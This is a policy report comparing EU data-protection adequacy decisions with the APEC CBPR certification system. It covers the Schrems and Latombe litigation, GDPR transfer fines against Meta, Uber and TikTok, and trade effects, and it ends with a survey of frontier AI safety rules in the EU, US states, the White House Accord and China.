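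Adequacy can also discourage a country from changing its law. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU and later reformed them through the Data (Use and Access) Act. The Commission extended the UK's expiring adequacy decision in June 2025 and renewed it in December, after reviewing the reforms. British ministers would have put that renewal at risk if they had loosened the rules too much.

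Across these cases, adequacy has had its most distinctive effect on institutions. A country can copy rules for companies without help from the EU, but it has less reason to make its regulator independent or let foreigners challenge its intelligence agencies unless free data flows depend on it.

### The United States and the Schrems cases

The EU alone decides whether another country's data protection is adequate, but its bargaining power depends on the partner. That power is weakest with the United States, because so many European organisations store and process their data with American cloud companies. The Commission has approved three special arrangements for the United States since 2000, although the country has no general federal privacy law and runs large foreign intelligence programmes.

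The arrangements have worked in much the same way for companies. A company voluntarily certifies that it follows a set of privacy principles and publicly promises to keep to them. As under the CBPR, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the promise, but here no accountability agent has to check the company first.

Legal challenges by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought down the first two arrangements. He complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and the Irish courts referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. In 2015, the Court struck down the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in *Schrems I*. Nash (2025) explains in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that Safe Harbor offered little more than self-certification by companies and left the American government's surveillance powers untouched.

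Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, with more detailed rules for companies and an ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance. The EU Court of Justice struck it down in 2020 in *Schrems II*, finding that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies, and that American law still allowed disproportionate bulk access to Europeans' data. The main defects in both frameworks concerned the US government, so companies could not have fixed them by complying more strictly.

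The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, therefore changed the government's rules more than the companies'. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate. It also provided for a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from Europeans and can issue decisions that bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission approved the framework in July 2023.

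More than 3,700 organisations had joined the Data Privacy Framework by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). That is far more than the number with CBPR certificates, even counting the subsidiaries those certificates cover. Companies have more reason to join the framework because it gives them a legal basis for receiving data from the whole EU, and certifying themselves is easier than passing an outside review. The large membership is therefore evidence of how much companies value legal access, but little evidence of how well they protect data.

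The United States conceded less than its partners in some ways. Congress passed no new law for the framework, and a president can revoke an executive order at any time. Nash thinks revocation is unlikely unless a president wants to end the adequacy decision, because losing it would bring American companies higher costs and more legal uncertainty. That commercial interest gives the arrangement some protection, but less than a statute would.

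### The Latombe challenge and the loss of independent regulators

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's 2023 decision. The General Court rejected the case on 3 September 2025.

Latombe argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not a real court, because it is part of the executive, as is the oversight board consulted when its judges are appointed. The General Court replied that the board's membership had to be bipartisan and that the rules adequately protected the judges' independence. Latombe also objected that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. The General Court held that *Schrems II* did not require prior approval and that later review was enough.

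The last objection was that American law has no general ban on important decisions made by automated means alone. The General Court accepted that there were gaps but thought them small. The GDPR still applies directly to many of the companies concerned, and American laws on matters such as credit, housing and employment cover most of the remaining cases.

The Commission won the case, but its victory was limited because the General Court considered only the facts as they stood in July 2023. The court relied on the oversight board's bipartisan membership, and in early 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. When Nash wrote in November 2025, the board no longer had enough members to make formal decisions.

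Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice of the appeal, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds. Two concern how the government appoints and dismisses the judges of the Data Protection Review Court, and whether an executive order can create a tribunal in the sense that EU law requires. The other two concern bulk collection without prior approval and the president's power to add to its permitted purposes in secret. Latombe did not repeat his earlier argument about automated decisions.

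The Court of Justice may never rule on these questions. In a discussion summarised in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* (2025), the law professor Theodore Christakis argued that Latombe had no standing to bring the case, since the decision affects him no differently from millions of other people. Joe Jones, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expected the Court to rule on the substance because the matter is so important. Christakis's reading follows the usual rules on who may sue, but the General Court had already considered the merits without deciding on standing. The appeal was still undecided on 19 November 2026.

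A dismissal for lack of standing would leave the framework in place without settling whether it is lawful. Schrems avoided the standing problem by complaining to a national regulator. He told the IAPP in August 2026 that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

A new problem arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's removal of a Federal Trade Commission member without cause. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's organisation, noyb, objected that EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and that the 2023 decision refers to the Federal Trade Commission 259 times. It urged the European Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way. The European Data Protection Board wrote to the Commission in July to ask for a review.

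American and European officials see no threat to the framework. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Department of Commerce, says the Federal Trade Commission can still enforce companies' promises, and that most complaints are resolved before they reach it, by the company, an independent complaints body or binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall, of the European Commission, says the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. She says the situation is still being assessed.

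The officials and noyb hardly disagree about the facts, but the officials ask whether the regulator can still act, while noyb asks whether it is free from political control. *Schrems II* gives noyb some support, since the ombudsperson's lack of independence was one reason the Court rejected Privacy Shield. But the ombudsperson dealt with surveillance, and the Court has not said whether the same reasoning applies to the enforcement of company promises. Kenneth Propp, who teaches EU law at Georgetown University, warned in November 2025 that a broad ruling on presidential power might also make the independence of the Data Protection Review Court untenable.

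If the framework fell, companies would have to return to standard contract clauses or binding corporate rules, which cost more to manage.

### Slow, selective and political

Critics, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, call adequacy slow, selective and political. The record supports some of these complaints more strongly than others.

The complaint that adequacy decisions are slow is fair if it refers to the whole process. Brazil's formal procedure was short, and most of the time went into building the law and the regulator and into the talks that followed. Part of that delay is the time a country needs to create real protection. Governments can join the CBPR sooner largely because it does not require the same changes.

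The high standard partly explains why there are few adequacy decisions, but the list is also uneven in ways the standard does not explain. Five of the 17 recipients are small European countries or territories, while no African country holds a decision yet. *What Brazil's Adequacy Status Will Mean For EU Data Flow* (Baladi, Lukic and Hubert, 2026) counts only three full decisions in Latin America, for Argentina in 2003, Uruguay in 2012 and Brazil. The Commission chooses which countries to assess, and said in a 2017 policy paper that it would consider trade, the volume of data flows and the overall political relationship.

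Political considerations are therefore an acknowledged factor in choosing countries. Brazil's decision came nine days after the EU signed its trade and partnership agreements with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc to which Brazil belongs. The Commission has also approved the United States again after each defeat in court. These decisions suggest that commercial importance affects which countries get attention and how hard the Commission tries to find a solution, though they don't show that it lowered the standard for Brazil. Adequacy assessments also raise a question of consistency, because EU law leaves national security largely to the member states, so an assessment can examine a foreign intelligence service more closely than EU law examines a European one.

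The Court of Justice is the main check on adequacy decisions. Anyone can complain to a national regulator about a transfer, which can lead the Court to strike down a decision that the Commission and the member states wanted to keep. This makes adequacy decisions less political in the long run, but also less predictable for the companies that rely on them.

Defenders can also point out that governments keep seeking adequacy decisions. In 2006 Graham Greenleaf, an Australian scholar of privacy law, predicted that EU adequacy findings would remain attractive. Since then Uruguay, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil have all obtained one. Some holders also belong to the CBPR, so access to an alternative has not ended the demand. Contracts limit adequacy's importance, because a company in a country without a decision can usually still receive European data by signing the right clauses,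 though adequacy would save it money and effort.

Kenya is the latest country to seek a decision. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reports that Kenya's data commissioner and the EU's justice commissioner welcomed the conclusion of negotiations in November. Their *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) describes the planned arrangement as mutual and as the first of its kind between the EU and an African country. The Board must still give its opinion and the member states must vote before data can flow freely.

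## Enforcement and trade effects of the two privacy systems

European regulators have fined Meta, Uber and TikTok about €2 billion in total for unlawfully sending personal data abroad. Under the CBPR, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has pursued companies that falsely claimed to be certified, and those companies paid no fines. The contrast is weaker than these totals suggest because Ireland's regulator imposed most of the €2 billion, and companies there can delay payment for years. The American and European cases also involved different conduct.

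### False claims under the CBPR

Vipvape, a San Francisco maker of hand-held vaporizers, stated in its privacy policy that it "abides by" the CBPR. According to the FTC (2016), no accountability agent had certified the company. The law firm Winston & Strawn's summary, *FTC order in APEC cross border case approved*, explains that the FTC read the policy's statement as an express or implied claim of certification. The false claim was enough for a case under American law on deceptive business practices.

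Vipvape settled in May 2016, promising not to misrepresent its membership of any privacy or security programme run by a government or self-regulatory body. Mondaq's *FTC joins CFPB in expanding oversight of deceptive practices* reports that the company neither admitted nor denied the charges and would face civil penalties only if it broke the law again.

According to the National Law Review, the FTC brought similar complaints in 2017 against three more companies: the software provider Sentinel Labs, the messaging app developer SpyChatter and the security software company Vir2us. None had ever held a certificate. The settlements barred the companies from further misrepresentation, according to *Three companies settle FTC charges that they deceived consumers*, PogoWasRight's copy of the FTC's announcement. These firms sold security or private messaging, so they had an obvious reason to advertise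 a privacy certificate, even one that few customers knew.

The FTC could prove all four cases by comparing a company's website with the public list of certified companies, which had only 15 names in 2016. It did not have to investigate how the companies handled personal data. The cases protect the certificate's credibility by challenging false claims of certification, but they don't show that the companies on the list kept their promises.

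The FTC has also acted against a certifier. In 2014 TRUSTe, which ran several privacy seals, paid $200,000 to settle charges that it had claimed to recheck companies every year but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The skipped checks were for TRUSTe's older seals, but the CBPR also depends on annual reviews by agents paid by the companies they review. TRUSTe remained an accountability agent after the settlement, and in 2016 it was still the only American one.

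### Whether anyone has punished a certified company

None of the FTC's four cases concerned a certified company that broke the CBPR requirements, and it is unclear whether anyone has ever punished such a company. Accountability agents publish only anonymised notes on complaints, so readers cannot tell which companies an agent disciplined or check whether the remedy worked.

The number of complaints is also hard to interpret. A low number may mean that certified companies behave well, or that customers don't know they can complain to an agent. Awareness of the CBPR is low even among companies and probably lower among the general public. Some breaches may also never be linked to the CBPR, because a regulator that caught a certified company misusing data would probably bring the case under domestic law, where the penalties are better established, and might not mention the certificate.

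The FTC's cases give companies little reason for the fear of extra enforcement that Latch reported, since the FTC pursued all four defendants for claiming a certificate without passing the review. An agent's power to refer a breach to a regulator is a legal risk, but there is little sign that agents use it often.

### European fines for unlawful transfers

The GDPR lets national regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for sending data abroad unlawfully. A company deals mainly with the regulator of the member state where it has its European headquarters. For Meta and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and for Uber it is the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

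| Company | Regulator and date | Fine | Destination of the data | Main legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | DPC, May 2023 | €1.2 billion | United States | Article 46(1): no appropriate safeguards |
| Uber | Dutch authority, August 2024 | €290 million | United States | Article 44: no valid basis for the transfer |
| TikTok | DPC, May 2025 | €530 million | China | Article 46(1), and Article 13(1)(f) on telling users about transfers |

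Meta kept sending Facebook users' data to the United States after the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield arrangement in 2020. It relied on standard contract clauses, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) found that these did not remove the risk of American surveillance that the Court had identified. The DPC did not propose a fine. Other national regulators applying the same law objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which settles such disputes, required one.

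The DPC also ordered Meta to stop sending data to the United States, which would have been far more disruptive than the fine. Before the order's deadline, the Data Privacy Framework gave American companies a new legal basis for receiving the data. Meta appealed the decision.

Uber sent European drivers' data to its American headquarters for more than two years without a valid legal tool for the transfer. The data included identity documents, location records and, for some drivers, criminal and medical information. Uber corrected the problem before the Dutch authority announced the fine, and said it would appeal.

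European regulators have also acted without imposing fines, often against organisations that used American services. *Privacy and/or Trade* (Chander and Schwartz, 2022) describes several examples from after Privacy Shield fell. Authorities in Austria and France found that websites using Google Analytics broke the law because the tool sent data to the United States. Bavaria's regulator called on a German company to stop using the newsletter service Mailchimp, and Portugal's barred the American company Cloudflare from the national census. Such orders probably changed behaviour sooner than billion-euro fines did, since a website owner can switch tools and has little reason to spend years in court defending the old one.

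### The TikTok case and access from China

TikTok stored European users' data outside China, but its employees in China could access it remotely. The DPC treated this as a transfer to China, as Arthur Cox's briefing *The TikTok decision* (2026) explains. China has no EU adequacy decision, so TikTok had to show that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The fine was €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026).

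The DPC found that TikTok had not shown equivalent protection and so had not addressed possible access by the Chinese authorities. According to Halpin, in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, TikTok replied that these authorities had never asked it for European user data and that it had never given them any. This does not really answer the finding, because the DPC's complaint concerned what TikTok could prove about the protection of the data, and a company that has received no requests may still receive one.

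TikTok appealed on 11 grounds, and in June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld both findings of infringement. TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data is adequately protected. The High Court thought this unworkable. It held that a company must be able to demonstrate the protection, and that a regulator may decide whether the company's assessment was good enough. The regulator does not have to study the foreign country's laws itself, because a gap in the company's assessment is enough to establish a breach.

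A company that transfers personal data from the EU to China bears the burden of proof. The European Commission must investigate a country's courts and intelligence agencies before it can issue an adequacy decision, but a regulator can act against a transfer to China without making any finding about Chinese law. It only needs to show that the company has not adequately assessed that law.

The High Court also held that a company must name the countries to which it transfers data. TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy had not mentioned China. TikTok argued that the GDPR requires privacy notices to be concise, but the High Court pointed out that TikTok's December 2022 policy gave the information in clear language.

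The High Court cancelled the DPC's orders against TikTok and asked the DPC to decide on them again. It found that the DPC should have considered a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok had submitted. The DPC had also failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's programme of added privacy measures, did not justify a milder approach. These errors might have affected the orders, but they did not affect the findings of infringement.

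### How little companies have paid

The DPC opened its TikTok inquiry in September 2021 and submitted a draft decision in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. The DPC issued its final decision in May 2025, and TikTok appealed that month.

Under Irish law, an appeal automatically suspends the duty to pay a fine but not other orders, according to *High Court* (Irish Legal News). The DPC had told TikTok to stop transfers to China if it could not bring them into line with the GDPR within six months. That order would have applied during the appeal, so TikTok asked the High Court to pause it. The company said that complying would cost billions of euros, most of which it could not recover if it later won. The DPC answered that the rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk. The High Court paused the order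 in November 2025, and its judgment, *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025), records both arguments.

The Supreme Court upheld the pause in April 2026, RTÉ reported, and the June judgment then cancelled the order. Des Hogan, who chairs the DPC, told Halpin that any new sanction would restart the process, and TikTok could appeal that too.

At the end of July 2026, Ireland's High Court referred four questions about Article 83, the GDPR's rule on setting fines, to the Court of Justice. It will decide TikTok's appeal in light of the answers (Newman, 2026, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*). Almost five years after the inquiry began, TikTok therefore had no enforceable duty to pay the fine or stop the transfers.

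TikTok's experience is typical of large Irish cases. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported in September that the DPC had imposed fines totaling about €4.5 billion and that companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent. Meta therefore cannot have paid its €1.2 billion fine either. A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable.

Unpaid fines can still influence companies. A large company has to plan for the possibility of losing, and TikTok's estimate of billions of euros suggests it took the order on transfers more seriously than the €530 million fine. But a fine that arrives many years after the conduct gives a company less reason to change quickly, and the courts paused and then cancelled the order that would have changed TikTok's conduct at once.

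### What the fines reveal about adequacy

None of the transfers that led to these three fines relied on an adequacy decision. Meta and Uber sent data to the United States mostly during the three years between the end of Privacy Shield and the approval of its successor, and China has never had an adequacy decision. The fines therefore show how the EU enforces the GDPR against companies that transfer data by other means, not how well adequacy decisions protect people.

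Adequacy moves much of the enforcement abroad. If a European company sends customer data to a company in Brazil, it does not have to assess Brazilian law because the Commission has already done so, and the European regulator therefore has no company assessment to criticise. If the Brazilian company then misuses the data, Brazil's regulator is mainly responsible for punishing it. A fair comparison of adequacy with the CBPR would require data on how often regulators in countries such as Brazil, Japan and South Korea act on behalf of Europeans, and the large European fines do not show this.

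The Uber and Meta cases show why companies value adequacy decisions. Each company had to find another legal basis for its transatlantic data transfers, and regulators rejected what it did. An adequacy decision removes that risk for as long as it lasts.

### Estimates of the effect on trade

To test whether an agreement increases trade, economists usually start with a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other features such as a shared language. They then check whether countries with the agreement trade more than the model predicts, and whether the difference appeared after the agreement began. Economists at the European University Institute applied this method to adequacy decisions and found a positive association with digital trade, meaning services that companies can deliver over the internet.

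The link between adequacy decisions and extra trade is plausible, since adequacy removes a legal cost, but it is difficult to prove that adequacy caused the increase. The European Commission weighs trade and data flows when it chooses which countries to assess, so countries whose digital trade with Europe is already growing are more likely to get a decision. Controlling for permanent differences between pairs of countries does not account for growth that was already under way.

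Adequacy decisions also tend to coincide with other agreements. Japan's came within days of its trade agreement with the EU taking effect in early 2019, and Brazil's came just after the agreements between the EU and Mercosur. If digital trade rises after an adequacy decision and another agreement, the trade figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

The small number of recipients makes the effect of adequacy decisions on trade even harder to measure. Several are tiny territories, and the United States trades so many digital services that it can dominate an average for the whole group. The two court rulings that struck down the American decisions would be a good test, because a real effect should shrink when the decision is gone, but many companies switched to contract clauses. Even flat trade after the rulings would therefore be hard to interpret. It might mean that adequacy had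 never mattered much, or that companies had found a more expensive way to keep transferring data.

Trade statistics are also an imperfect measure. They record the value of services sold, but many of those services involve little personal data, and a company can send a subsidiary large amounts of data without selling it anything.

A similar estimate for the CBPR would be nearly impossible to make from national statistics, because so few companies are certified that any effect would be lost among millions of other transactions. A researcher would have to compare certified companies with similar ones that had not applied. Even that comparison could mislead, because the companies that choose certification are often large exporters that might have grown anyway.

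The evidence for the CBPR is therefore mostly testimony. Besides easier contract negotiations, Latch reports that one certified company believed a government-backed outside certificate had helped it win trust in several markets. These benefits are believable, but nobody quantified them, and companies that have paid for a certificate have some reason to speak well of it.

Chander and Schwartz count 61 countries outside the EU that now have their own test of whether foreign privacy law is adequate. The tests vary widely, and a company that works in many of these countries must satisfy each one separately. Chander and Schwartz argue that this favours the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers, and harms small firms and service providers in poorer countries that want to sell to richer ones.

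The number of national tests is solid evidence that the rules have fragmented. The argument about who gains is inferred from compliance costs, not from measured losses of trade, although it fits Latch's finding that many small firms could not afford the CBPR either. Chander and Schwartz propose a global privacy agreement within the World Trade Organization, with privacy experts writing its substantive rules. They also call voluntary schemes for companies, which the United States and the EU both accept in some form, an "escape valve" that keeps data moving while governments disagree.

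All these estimates and arguments concern only T, the trade cost in the OECD's expression W = D − T, and not D, the domestic effect. A privacy arrangement could increase trade and still leave people worse off if it let their data go to places with weak protection.

### Whether adequacy works better

Adequacy appears to have the stronger record. Governments have reformed their regulators to obtain a decision, European fines are far larger than any under the CBPR, and there is at least some statistical evidence of a gain in trade. But adequacy differs from the CBPR in several ways at once, so these results may not come from its method of aligning countries with one strong standard. The record alone therefore doesn't show that governments should prefer that method to a shared certificate.

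The size of the EU's market is the most obvious alternative explanation. A government that wins an adequacy decision gains easier access to hundreds of millions of relatively rich consumers. A small country could copy the EU's procedure without any foreign government changing its law in response. The 61 countries in Chander and Schwartz's count are a partial check on this explanation. If unilateral tests were enough, their spread should have made laws converge, but Chander and Schwartz describe increasingly divergent requirements. Adequacy seems to align other countries' laws mainly when the jurisdiction applying it has a market that others badly need.

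The GDPR is also compulsory, while the CBPR applies only to companies that volunteer, and they can leave. The fines on Meta, Uber and TikTok came from the GDPR's general rules, and the EU could have imposed them even if it had never issued an adequacy decision. Comparing the two systems by their fines therefore mainly shows the difference between a compulsory law and a voluntary promise. It would be fairer to compare CBPR certification with GDPR certification, but the latter has hardly been used for transfers.

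The high success rate among formal candidates for adequacy reflects careful selection, so a country picked at random would not necessarily have the same success. A government that expects to fail has little reason to start years of talks, and the Commission has little reason to open a formal procedure that it expects to end in refusal. Brazil, for example, had a law modelled closely on the European one long before the procedure began.

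Finally, neither uptake nor fines measure privacy. A scheme may have many members because it is useful or because it requires very little of them. Large fines may reflect vigorous enforcement or frequent lawbreaking by companies. To find out whether people's data is safer under one system, researchers would need comparable figures on misuse, such as breaches or unlawful government access, for data transferred under each.

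The evidence does support the narrower claim that legal benefits encourage companies to join. The Data Privacy Framework, which gives companies legal access to European data, has drawn far more of them than the CBPR, although it is also easier to join. Within the CBPR, one company told Latch that growing demand for certificates came particularly from Japan and Singapore, two countries that give the certificates legal effect. Latch also reports that regulation, more often than not, decides whether companies seek certification.

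The enforcement record also supports the claim that penalties come from a regulator with power over the company itself. The FTC could act against Vipvape because Vipvape is American. Ireland's DPC could act against TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, because TikTok serves Europeans through an Irish subsidiary. The DPC did not need an agreement with China or help from Chinese officials.

That power has limits when the conduct takes place abroad. TikTok had consistently told the DPC that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. Shortly before the decision, it reported that it had stored a limited amount there, according to Duball's *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*. The DPC could fine the Irish subsidiary, but it had relied on the company to say truthfully where the data was stored.

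## What the United States, the EU and China require of frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, most rules on frontier AI depend on developers' own reports. The main exception is in the EU, where the European Commission has had the power to examine models itself since 2 August 2026. In the United States, California has a law in force, New York and Illinois have laws that take effect in January 2027, and the federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments. China reviews AI services before they reach the public, but its binding rules mainly concern the content those services produce.

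### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose AI models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, and heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold that it considers just as risky.

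According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the developer of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk systems did not delay them. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

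The Act describes the four duties only broadly. The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it commit to writing a safety framework and, before releasing each model, giving a report on its risks to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

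The Code also commits signatories to use independent outside evaluators. A developer can go without them if the model is similar to one that it has already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified experts. Companies objected that this went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out. A developer that does not sign must still meet the four duties and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

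For the first year the duties applied, the Commission had no power to punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be about $600 million.

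### Three state laws with one template

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and described it as part of a push by states to act where Congress had not, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law.

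Large parts of three state laws are word for word the same: the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", a company that made such a model and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

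The ten-fold difference in thresholds could greatly affect how many models the rules cover. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The count of three is probably too low, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used for their newest models and the state laws also count later training such as fine-tuning.

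A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using them internally. The laws let the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, much as American consumer law does when a company promises to follow the CBPR.

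When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

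Illinois goes further than the other two states on audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The audit tests compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass even if its model is risky.

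Lawmakers in the other two states considered compulsory outside checks but dropped them. According to CSIS, New York's first draft included them but met fierce opposition, and California's legislature added them in July 2025 and then removed them. CIO Dive reported that California's governor signed two further bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The bills appear to make outside checks easier to obtain without requiring developers to have them.

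Unlike California, New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register, name their main owners and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, while New York removed similar protections from its bill.

In each state, only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the main duties. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of the three laws lets officials test a model or order a developer to withdraw it.

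These laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that overrides state rules, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 yields to any federal law that pre-empts it. All three laws let the state accept a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, but none lets it accept a foreign one.

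### The White House Accord and other federal measures

The federal government has no comparable law for frontier developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as companies policing themselves.

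The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

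The companies did not agree on a date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might wait a long time for the findings. A signatory that misses a date faces no fine. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, where the same companies risk fines based on their global turnover.

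Federal testing before release is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The June 2026 executive order on early access added a separate framework, which the administration had not published by 9 September. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates urged the president to release the framework and objected to a confidential process.

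The US government has compulsory powers outside AI law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It could do this at once, without proving that Anthropic had broken a safety rule.

### China's filing, labelling and standards

China regulates AI through measures on particular services rather than one general AI law. The most important for developers of large models is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, which covers services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator reviews the model before launch,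 so the filing works much like a licence.

China's standards committee TC260 set out what the assessment should cover in its basic security requirements, published in 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard. They list 31 risks, mostly about content, such as output that violates "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes people's rights. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The requirements are much more specific than American state laws, but the tests mainly cover forbidden content and hardly at all the ability to help build weapons or escape human control.

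Since 1 September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Users must be able to see or hear the label, and the company must put another in the file's metadata.

Chinese officials can inspect a public AI service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can also order the company to correct a problem or suspend the service. Fines come from other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law. Since January 2026, its amended version has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches.

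Chinese authorities have addressed the dangers that American and European rules focus on, but mostly in guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which TC260 and other bodies released in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, though companies have no legal duty to follow it.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards would presumably cover development and internal testing, which the 2023 measures leave out.

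### The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

The other large AI economies require less of frontier developers. The United Kingdom has relied on its AI Security Institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under Japan's 2025 AI promotion law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law sets no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the American state laws. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Its highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

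### The rules side by side

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, from January 2027 | White House Accord | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Code signatories give one to the AI Office and publish a summary where it helps to reduce risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Only a timetable for safety controls | No |
| Testing before release | Developer must evaluate the model | Developer follows its own framework and publishes a summary of results | As in California | As in California | Not among the dated commitments | Security assessment and official review before public launch |
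| Outside audit | Code signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Optional |
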